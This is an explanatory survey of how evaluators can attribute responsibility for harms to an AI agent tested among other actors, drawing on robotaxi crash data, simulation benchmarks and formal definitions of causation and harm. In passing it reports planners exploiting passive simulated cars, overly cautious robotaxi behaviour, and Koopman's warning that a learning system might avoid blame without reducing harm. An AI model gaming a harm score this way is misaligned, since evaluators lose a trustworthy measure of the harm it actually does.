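# Attributing responsibility for harms in evaluations of AI agents among other actors

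## What has to be decided when an agent is scored for harm

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as a program that drives a car or one that carries out tasks on a company's computers. Evaluators seldom test such a system alone. A driving program shares a real or simulated road with other vehicles, and a software agent exchanges messages with people and other programs. Several actors often contribute to a harm in these settings. Attributing responsibility means deciding how much of the harm counts against the agent under test, which is the AI system being scored. The other actors are everyone and everything else that acts in the test. A scoring rule turns what happened into a number that the evaluator counts against the agent under test.

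A harm score can record that an AI system drove badly without implying that the system is guilty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes the standard view that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so legal and moral responsibility for what it does must be traced to people and institutions.

### Why the outcome does not settle the score

Scoring an agent by the number of collisions in a test can penalize it for collisions that other drivers cause. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

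Collisions of this kind are common in simulation because many testing tools search for them. In *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several such tools against Apollo 8.0, Baidu's driving software, for 12 hours at a time and examined the reported violations, which included collisions, illegal line crossings, red-light running and failures to arrive. On a four-lane straight road, the car under test had induced 15% of the violations found by AV-Fuzzer, 17% of those found by AutoFuzz, 49% of CRISCO's and 74% of BehAVExplor's. In typical violations that the car did not induce, a simulated vehicle hit it from behind while it was stopped, sped through a red light or changed lanes abruptly just ahead of it. The paper also cites an earlier search that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all of which were traced to the other vehicles by manual diagnosis.

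These percentages describe tools that try to provoke trouble, so they are not a guide to ordinary traffic. Lu and colleagues were also presenting their own tool, for which the share was above 80%. The percentages depend on judgments about responsibility, because the researchers had to attribute the violations before they could count them. They did this with a diagnosis program based on a language model, a causal-analysis program and their own inspection.

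### Careless actors and actors that cannot react

Another actor can contribute to a harm by being careless or by being non-reactive. A careless actor takes less care than the situation reasonably requires, like a driver who changes lanes without looking. A non-reactive actor follows a fixed course and does not adjust to the agent under test. Some non-reactive actors follow a script, and others come from log replay, a simulation in which the other actors repeat movements that sensors recorded in the real world.

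A non-reactive actor can hit the agent even if the driver in the recording was careful. Suppose a recording contains a driver who kept a proper distance behind a human-driven car. In the replay, the agent under test takes that car's place and brakes earlier than the human did. The driver behind would have braked too, but the replayed car follows its recorded path and hits the agent from behind.

Simulated actors also vary in how reactive they are. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) studied nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners, the programs that choose a car's path. Its standard reactive cars follow the vehicle ahead but do not perceive vehicles in the next lane, so they ignore a car that is trying to merge, or brake too hard once it has merged. The researchers replaced them with actors trained on real traffic data and re-ran the same 14 planners.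 Nearly all scores fell, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns.

### Four questions inside one number

Anyone who designs a scoring rule has to decide, explicitly or by default, whether the agent was involved in the harm, whether its conduct made a difference, whether that conduct fell below a standard, and how much of the harm to attribute to the agent.

Involvement is the easiest to establish. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark "regardless of who was at fault". By that count, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers,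 counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

A written account of a crash can make it hard to tell even which vehicle struck the other. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the reports that operators of automated vehicles file with the US road-safety regulator, and used the points of contact, not fault, to determine which vehicle did the striking. Jang also had a language model classify the crashes from the operators' narratives, with instructions to use geometry alone. The model's answer matched in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the contact points showed that the automated vehicle struck the other.

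Physical contact is a poor guide to whether an agent's behaviour made a difference to the outcome of a crash. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In another case nothing touched the Waymo, but a routing error had taken it onto a freeway, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. An SUV trying to do the same then collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

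If the Waymo had not been standing there, the SUV would have had nothing to steer around. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some action had been different, and its usefulness depends on the alternative chosen. A car waiting at a red light also makes a difference to the driver who runs into it, since there would have been no crash in an empty lane, but few people would blame the waiting car. So the evaluator has to say what else the agent could have done, and formal definitions of cause disagree about how to make the comparison.

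Whether conduct was wrong is a separate question from whether it made a difference, since either can be true without the other. Negligence law tests for each. As Porter and colleagues explain, the defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Judging whether conduct was wrong also requires choosing a standard. Understanding AI asked the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith about crashes in which another car hits a Waymo that has stopped in a no-stopping zone. Smith offered two ways to look at the stop, whether it was lawful and whether a taxi would have stopped there, which could easily give different answers.

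None of this yet determines each actor's share of responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a threshold, so an actor counts as a cause whether or not it was the most important one. Two drivers can therefore both have driven badly and both have caused a crash. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) analyses such a case. One car turns onto a road in front of another, which keeps accelerating. The turning car was irresponsible to merge when it did, and at first it bore the greater responsibility for avoiding a conflict. But the car already on the road violated the model's safety constraint by much more in the moments before the crash, and the analysis finds it ultimately culpable.

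Responsibility can also be divided according to each agent's ability to avoid the harm. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two cars that approach a snowy junction and both fail to brake. Their method assigns more responsibility to the car that had the better chance of stopping.

The evaluator also has to decide where one harm ends and another begins. In San Francisco in 2023, a vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. An evaluator who scores the episode as a single harm can't separate the dragging, which resulted from the robotaxi's own manoeuvre, from the initial collision with the other vehicle.

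In practice, one rule may settle several of these questions at once. Hagedorn and colleagues describe how, in nuPlan, an at-fault collision sets the score for the whole scenario to zero, while other collisions do not trigger that penalty. This is a fault filter, a scoring rule that excludes harms the evaluator judges not to be the fault of the agent under test. It treats fault as a yes-or-no matter, so it cannot assign the agent partial responsibility.

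### What the score is for

The best rule may depend on how the score will be used. To rank systems against each other, an evaluator mainly needs them all to face the same difficulty. A collision that no driver could have avoided then lowers every system's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. This no longer holds when the other actors behave unrealistically in a way that some systems can exploit. Planners can exploit nuPlan's passive cars by driving aggressively, and Hagedorn and colleagues found that these cars did distort the rankings.

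Training turns the score into an incentive. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) suggests building a formal definition of responsibility into an AI system by requiring it to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. Mu and Najib compute how agents would act if they weighed responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey. Under such schemes, training gives a driving program no incentive to prevent crashes that are other drivers' fault unless the score penalizes them. But penalizing the program for crashes it could not have avoided may teach it to hang back, which can also cause harm. Understanding AI judged that Waymo's mistakes, including the stop on the freeway, were almost always due to excessive caution, though the crash reports do not show whether training was the reason.

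Engineers looking for defects want something narrower. *AuthSim* (2025) describes simulated cars that deliberately ram a normally driving test car, and dismisses these collisions as having no practical significance because they do not help improve the test car's driving. Accident investigators sometimes go further and avoid the language of responsibility altogether. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame.

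A regulator deciding whether to approve a system is trying to predict harm that has not happened yet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and proposed a target rate a thousand times lower for self-driving cars. Checking that target by counting accidents would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They wanted instead to prove in advance that a car will never be part of the cause of an accident and will be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, with regulators helping to set the parameters that define "reasonable". Counting has become more practical since then. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, which is enough to compare injury rates but still under 1% of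 the 30 billion miles needed.

Compensation requires an actual victim, because liability is what Porter and colleagues call backward-looking and arises only once a harm has occurred. The division of responsibility matters most when the purpose is compensation, since somebody has to pay for each part of the loss, and the person closest to the harm can be held responsible for too much of it. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

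### A car cuts in at two distances

A single road situation can show how scoring rules differ. The agent under test drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) cuts in ahead of it without warning and holds its speed. The agent does not brake and hits the car from behind.

The agent closes on the other car at 30 − 20 = 10 metres per second. The gap divided by that speed is the time before contact if neither vehicle changes speed.

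| | Wide-gap version | Narrow-gap version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the agent could first perceive the cut-in | 24 m | 18 m |
| Time to contact without braking | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |

The two versions are otherwise the same, including the agent's failure to brake and the 10 m/s difference in speed at impact. These facts don't establish what kind of actor the other car is. A human driver who noticed the agent approaching could have sped up or moved back out of the lane, but a car in a log replay could not have done either.

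### The same problem between software agents

The same problem arises outside driving. Suppose a software agent under test has to clear old files from a company's server. Another agent falsely reports that it has backed them up. The agent under test deletes the files without checking, and the company loses them. The false report corresponds to the cut-in, and the failure to check corresponds to the failure to brake.

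*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such events cascading reliability failures, in which one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) documents a small case in which two agents had to agree on a route across a street map, but only one could see walls. That agent swapped rows and columns, so it reported several walls where its own map had none. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never challenged the list of walls, and the error went into the agreed route.

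*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and repeatedly found that an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and someone then acted on it. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs without a human check, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

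A plain text search, which needed no such judgement, found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs from one public collection. In 25 of these, the testing software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels nevertheless attribute each of these 25 failures to an agent.

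## Counting every harm, whoever was at fault

The simplest scoring rule counts every harm in which the agent was involved, whoever was at fault. The evaluator does the same for human drivers or a rival system and compares the two rates. Road-safety statistics already work this way, since deaths per mile include the crashes of careful and careless drivers alike. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that robotaxi crashes should be counted the same way. Much of his argument concerns what goes wrong when a company counts only the crashes in which its own cars were at fault.

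### The trouble with judging fault

Courts can take years to decide who was at fault in a serious crash, and the victim may not sue for months. An evaluator who needs a figure sooner has to choose how to record the crash before a court rules, and the company can meanwhile report that it was not to blame. Many cases end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If the score depended on court findings, Koopman argues, a company could pay to keep a crash off its record. He also expects the findings to favour companies, because a pedestrian with moderate injuries and no insurer may not find a lawyer willing to take the case.

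When no court decides who was at fault, the decision is often left to the company, which holds the sensor recordings and writes the crash report. Koopman cites an operator whose robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle twice on one trip. The operator blamed the tow truck for carrying the vehicle "improperly", but later issued a recall to fix the problem in its own cars. Some evidence suggests that this kind of framing influences readers. In Jang's study, a language model working from operators' narratives misclassified most of the crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other, even though it is easier to tell who struck whom than who was at fault.

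Fault also rarely lies entirely with one party. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case modelled on a real robotaxi crash. A robotaxi begins a left turn at night across the path of a speeding car. The car is in a turn-only lane, so the robotaxi's software predicts that it will slow down and turn. Instead, the car continues straight without slowing, the robotaxi makes an emergency stop directly in its path, and the collision injures several people. The robotaxi company then says that the other driver was more at fault and that the injuries should not count against its safety record.

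Koopman and Widen reply that a crash would probably still have happened if the oncoming car had kept to the speed limit, and that the robotaxi could have waited. A filter that drops every crash in which the agent bears less than half the fault would hide this bad decision. Koopman and Widen would let a company exclude a crash only if its share of the fault was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent. US states also have different rules for dividing fault, so the same crash could count in one state and not in another.

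### A robotaxi that is never at fault

Even if fault could be judged quickly and impartially, counting only at-fault crashes would not reward a self-driving car for avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause, for example by hanging back from a car that looks likely to run a red light.

Koopman uses a thought experiment to show how misleading the filter can be. A robotaxi brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, and human drivers keep hitting it from behind because they choose their following distance by what they expect of other humans. The following driver gets the blame each time, yet the robotaxi's total crash rate is twice that of human drivers.

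Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are at fault in 50, while robotaxis have 200 crashes over the same distance and are at fault in none. If only at-fault crashes count, the robotaxis get a perfect score of 0 and the humans get 50. The total is 200 crashes for the robotaxis and 100 for the humans, which is much closer to what a passenger would want to know. Koopman adds that a machine-learning system might find ways to avoid blame without reducing harm.

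One reply is that braking hard for no reason is itself careless, so a better test of fault would catch it. That test would need to establish why the car braked, and the operator has most of the evidence. Understanding AI found two crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind after what may have been phantom braking, meaning braking for a hazard that isn't there. Waymo reported that the car in one crash had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, but gave no reason for the braking in the other.

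The thought experiment does not describe Waymo's fleet as a whole. *Rise of the machines* (2026), the study behind the insurance institute's figures, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. More recent figures from Waymo show 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. This is the smallest percentage reduction the company reports for any type of injury crash. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

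Abrupt braking could also distort measures that don't assign fault. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, against 1.0 for human drivers. If a fleet began to brake so abruptly that other cars hit it twice as often, this ratio would halve even though the fleet was no better at avoiding hitting others. Jang acknowledges this risk but sees no sign of it, because the driverless cars in these crashes were not stationary unusually often. This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the next one hits it. The lower rate at which driverless cars were rear-ended is better evidence.

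### Dividing a death equally among the vehicles

An evaluator who ignores fault still has to decide how much of a shared crash to count against each vehicle. Koopman divides the deaths equally among the vehicles involved, so a crash that involves *n* vehicles and kills *d* people adds *d*/*n* deaths to each vehicle's record. For example, a three-vehicle crash with one death adds one third of a death to each record.

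The advantage is that the charges from each crash sum to the number of people who died in it, so the charges across all vehicles sum to the total number of deaths. Dividing that total by the total distance driven gives the usual rate of deaths per mile. If the evaluator instead charged a full death to each of three vehicles in a crash that killed one person, the records would show three deaths. If the evaluator charged only the vehicles at fault, the records would omit any death for which nobody was to blame.

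Koopman calls equal division the only arithmetic that matches fleet deaths per mile, though strictly, any shares that add up to one would preserve the total, including shares based on percentages of fault. Only equal shares also treat every vehicle alike, which an evaluator must do when conduct must not affect the score.

Koopman applied the method to Waymo when, by his count, it had been involved in two fatal crashes. One was a three-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and another car then hit the motorcycle. The other was a pile-up in which an SUV ran at high speed into vehicles stopped in traffic, including a Waymo. Koopman counted seven vehicles in the pile-up, so Waymo's total was 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 deaths. Understanding AI's *After 50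 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* put the number at six, which would make the total 0.50.

Koopman admits that these shares can seem too high for some vehicles and too low for others. The Waymo in the pile-up was standing still, yet it receives one seventh of a death, the same share as the SUV that caused the crash. Equal division makes more sense for a fleet than for a single crash, because a fleet that drives recklessly will be in more crashes, so its total will rise.

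Koopman compared the 0.47 with a human figure of about 0.63 and judged the two roughly comparable, while warning that there was far too little data for confidence. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles, if they average one per 100 million. A sum of shares should instead be compared with the expected number of crashes, which is 1. On Koopman's own assumptions, Waymo's figure was about half the human one, though two crashes are too few to establish a difference. The total is also out of date. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. His death would add one half to the total if only those two vehicles were involved.

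In the cut-in example, the collision involves two vehicles, so the evaluator charges the agent half of the harm in both the wide-gap and the narrow-gap version. The charge does not depend on the extra 6 metres or on whether the other car could have reacted.

The rule can still reward skill over many runs. Suppose an evaluator runs each version 100 times. An agent that never brakes has 200 collisions and a total charge of 100. A second agent that avoids every wide-gap collision has a total charge of 50. If a fault filter attributed every collision to the car that cut in, both agents would have a charge of 0.

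### How Waymo counts its crashes

Waymo also ignores fault in its main safety figures, but it counts vehicles instead of dividing harm. Each Waymo in a crash counts as one crashed vehicle, and so does each human-driven vehicle in the benchmark. Waymo explains the choice with an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and collides with an outside car also has a rate of 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that with the humans' 0.5 crashes per 100 miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous, even though the rate of crashed vehicles is the same for both.

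Equal division passes the same test, since the robotaxi would be assigned half a crash in 100 miles, which matches the human rate. Waymo objects that fractional counting gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. Dividing the number of people injured is also impractical with the federal crash reports, because they record only the worst injury in each crash and not how many people were hurt.

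Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas (55 fewer crashes). It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

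Waymo's comparison counts crashes "regardless of who was at fault", but only if something touched the Waymo vehicle. Police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so this rule keeps the two sides comparable. It also excludes the crash in which a pickup truck fell from a freeway after an SUV tried to get around a stopped Waymo, even though the Waymo's conduct mattered far more there than in many crashes that count.

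### The case against charging a stationary car

Supporters of a fault filter ask why a company's reputation should suffer for crashes its cars did not cause. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes from February to August 2025, and the Waymo was not moving in 24 of them. In one, a pickup truck being towed came loose and rolled back into a Waymo at a traffic light, which better driving software could hardly have prevented. Of the 41 crashes that involved a driving error, 37 seemed to be mostly or completely the fault of other drivers. According to Koopman, supporters also say that a robotaxi's sensors record enough to make fault easier to establish than in ordinary crashes.

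A reader who commented on Koopman's article made the argument statistically. If an average driver is blameless in about half of fatal crashes, a perfect driver would still have about half the average death rate, and 0.47 would put Waymo closer to perfect than to average. This assumes that a perfect driver can't avoid crashes that are someone else's fault. Waymo's injury figures suggest otherwise, because no driver could cut total injury crashes by 82% if half of them were beyond a driver's control.

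Crashes into stationary cars also distort the comparison less than the objection implies, because people also drive into the back of human-driven cars at red lights, and the human benchmark includes those crashes. The objection is stronger in simulation. When a testing tool sends cars to ram the agent, a raw total of crashes mostly measures the tool, unless the evaluator puts a second driver through the same attacks.

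Koopman recommends publishing both at-fault and total figures. If he had to choose one measure, it would be deaths per mile regardless of fault, but a total can hide deaths that were the car's fault. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Few people would excuse those deaths just because the total had fallen. Koopman and Widen therefore want a company to show that its cars do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes. Comparing the two measures could also show whether robotaxis had made the roads safer or had only shifted blame onto human drivers.

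Koopman would not rely on the fault measure until its defects had been fixed. He wants objective methods, open to outside review and funded in a way that does not favour the companies. The measure would also have to handle pending cases and confidential settlements, correct for victims' weaker bargaining position, and reward defensive driving. Waymo declines to publish fault information because, it says, fault is "a legal determination". But it cites insurance studies, one of which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles. Insurance claims depend on who was liable, so they are close to an at-fault measure and share many of the weaknesses Koopman describes.

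## Charging the agent for the harms it caused

An evaluator could charge the agent only for harms it caused, instead of charging every vehicle involved in a crash. This requires a definition of "cause" that works when several actors contribute to one harm, and the most familiar definition sometimes fails in those cases.

### The but-for test

An action is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts use this test, and it often gives a sensible answer. In the software example, the company would still have its data if the other agent's report of a backup had been true, or if the agent under test had checked and left the files alone. The false report and the unchecked deletion are therefore both but-for causes, and the test does not rank them or divide the loss between them.

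The but-for test fails when two actions are each enough to cause the harm. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, by the philosopher Sander Beckers, describes two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. If either sniper had held fire, the victim would still have died. Neither shot is a but-for cause, so a scoring rule based on the test would charge neither sniper. Nor would it charge either of two software agents that each send a command to wipe the same folder at the same moment.

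A similar problem arises when one sniper is slightly faster and the other bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed. The faster sniper plainly killed the victim, but without that shot the slower bullet would have done so, so the fatal shot is not a but-for cause either.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

A structural causal model represents a situation as a set of variables. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others is determined by an equation. To find out what would have happened if an actor had acted differently, the evaluator replaces the equation for that actor's action with the alternative action and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

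For the simultaneous shots, let A₁ equal 1 if the first sniper shoots and 0 if not, and define A₂ the same way for the second sniper. Let V equal 1 if the victim dies and 0 if not. The equation V = max(A₁, A₂) means that the victim dies if at least one sniper shoots.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an "actual cause" in 2001, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. An action or combination of actions, X = x, is an actual cause of a harm φ if it meets three conditions:

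- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative x′ such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single action that passes that test is also an actual cause. The definition also allows holding some facts fixed while changing the action.

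With the simultaneous shots, AC1 holds because both snipers shot and the victim died. Neither shot meets AC2 alone. Changing A₁ to 0 leaves V at 1, even with A₂ held at its actual value of 1, and the same is true with the shots reversed. Changing both shots to 0 makes V 0, so the pair meets AC2. The pair also meets AC3, because neither shot meets AC2 by itself. The pair is therefore the cause, and each shot is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes, so a scoring rule would have to charge for parts as well.

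The case of the faster sniper needs two more variables, H₁ for whether the faster bullet hits and H₂ for whether the slower one does. The slower bullet hits only if its sniper shoots and the faster bullet has not already hit. It did not hit, so H₂ = 0. If the evaluator holds H₂ at 0 and removes the faster sniper's shot, the victim survives, so that shot is an actual cause of the death. Removing the slower sniper's shot never saves the victim, whichever variables the evaluator holds fixed, so that shot is not a cause. For the same reason, an agent that deletes a folder a second before another agent would have deleted it is a cause of the loss.

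Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) show in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, under the definition, a group's actions are a cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the other agents act as the model prescribes. In their example, a detector signals an obstacle ahead of a car whose human driver is distracted, and a driving assistant brakes. The detector and the assistant are each a cause of the car avoiding the obstacle, since the distracted driver would not have braked. If the modeller had assumed an attentive driver, the car would have stopped without either of them.

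### What else the agent could have done

In both versions of the cut-in example, the cut-in is a but-for cause of the crash, because the agent would otherwise have had a clear lane. The failure to brake is also a but-for cause only if braking would have prevented the crash.

Suppose full braking slows the agent by 7.5 m/s every second. The agent has to lose 10 m/s to match the speed of the car ahead, and the gap shrinks by 10² / (2 × 7.5) = 6.7 m while it brakes. A human driver also needs time to notice the danger and reach the brake. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by another 15 m before braking starts, for a total of 21.7 m.

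| Alternative | Gap needed | Wide gap (24 m) | Narrow gap (18 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 6.7 m | No crash | No crash |
| Full braking after 1.5 s | 21.7 m | No crash | Crash at 7.4 m/s |
| No braking (what happened) | – | Crash at 10 m/s | Crash at 10 m/s |

In the wide-gap version, braking would have prevented the crash even after a human delay, so the failure to brake is a but-for cause. In the narrow-gap version, the failure to brake is a cause if the agent could have braked at once, but not if the evaluator limits the agent to human reaction times. The Halpern–Pearl definition does not settle which comparison is right, so the evaluator chooses one when listing the values that the braking variable can take.

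The agent counts as a cause if any alternative on the list would have prevented the harm, so adding options makes that finding easier to reach. If the list includes staying in the parking lot, the decision to drive becomes a but-for cause of almost every crash the agent is in, and the evaluator is back to counting nearly all of them.

Whether the agent caused the harm also depends on how the harm is described. In the narrow-gap version, braking after 1.5 seconds would have reduced the speed at impact from 10 to 7.4 m/s. By that standard, the agent did not cause the crash, but it did make the crash more severe. An evaluator who scores injuries could charge it for the difference.

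### Causing an event and harming someone

An action can injure someone and still leave them better off than they would have been without it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit that car in 8 seconds, but it is designed to give its human driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It therefore steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

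To decide whether the car harmed Bob, an evaluator needs a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as the baseline and measure how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken it. The harm is an average over the outcomes that might have followed the default action:

harm = Σ P(*y*\* under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*))

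Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y*\* is a possible outcome of the default action, and U measures how well off the person is. The maximum limits harm to cases in which the default would have been better, while cases in which it would have been worse count as benefit.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient.

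Both treatments raise survival by 0.3 compared with no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. To make an AI system prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the utility that the system maximizes. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Calculating the harm requires a causal model, not just survival statistics, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

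It also needs a default action, which Richens and colleagues leave to the analyst. They consider a doctor who leaves a patient untreated when clinical guidelines require a particular treatment. The natural default is to give that treatment, so the doctor's inaction harmed the patient. For a passing bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is to do nothing, so the same inaction does no harm. In the cut-in example, if the default is braking after a human reaction delay, the harm the agent did is the whole injury in the wide-gap version, but only the extra injury from the faster impact in the narrow-gap version.

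Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The action "strictly" harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse.

Bob's case shows the difference between harm and strict harm. Suppose the manufacturer lets the car choose only between steering into the fence and doing nothing, and the default is that Bob is uninjured. The analysis holds fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car. Without the turn into the fence, Bob would then have been unhurt, so the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash. Bob, however, says he could have steered around the obstacle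 if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option and he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The disagreement is about which options to allow, as in the narrow-gap version of the cut-in.

The two groups also criticize each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient who then has a rare and severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that in such a case the prescription should be compared with no treatment.

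In their own counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will do so if the officer stays put. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, an evaluator may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's inaction caused the death. It therefore counts as a harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, even though the officer could not have saved the soldier.

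This objection matters a great deal for tests with several actors. Another driver may have reacted to the agent's alternative manoeuvre in a way that made it useless. In that case, an evaluator who holds the driver's behaviour fixed will wrongly conclude that the manoeuvre would have prevented the harm.

### What the agent could know

A train driver whose train hits a car that crossed the tracks illegally has caused a death, but few people would hold the driver responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure that takes account of what an agent could expect before it acted. They compare the action *a* with each alternative *a*′ and calculate how much more likely *a* made the harm:

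δ = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *a*′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = δ × (N − max(c(*a*′) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, which might be effort, time or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative produces.

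Suppose that after the wide-gap cut-in, the agent should have expected a 95% chance of a crash if it kept going and a 5% chance if it braked hard, so δ = 0.90. Hard braking carries some risk for the passengers and the car behind, so let its cost be 2 units higher than that of keeping going, with N = 10. The degree of blameworthiness is then 0.90 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.72. If only one car in 1,000 would cut in so closely, dropping back before the cut-in would have reduced the chance of a crash by at most 0.001, so the agent would bear almost no blame for staying where it was.

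The measure applies to one outcome at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine six people in danger and someone who can pull a lever. Five will die regardless, but pulling the lever would cut the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no drawbacks, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five.

The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe the trip is safe, and a lazy doctor may not have read a drug's warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by what the doctor would have believed after reading the warning. This choice is essential for AI agents, because a driving program with poor perception would otherwise earn a better score by failing to detect hazards. But someone must then decide what the program should have detected.

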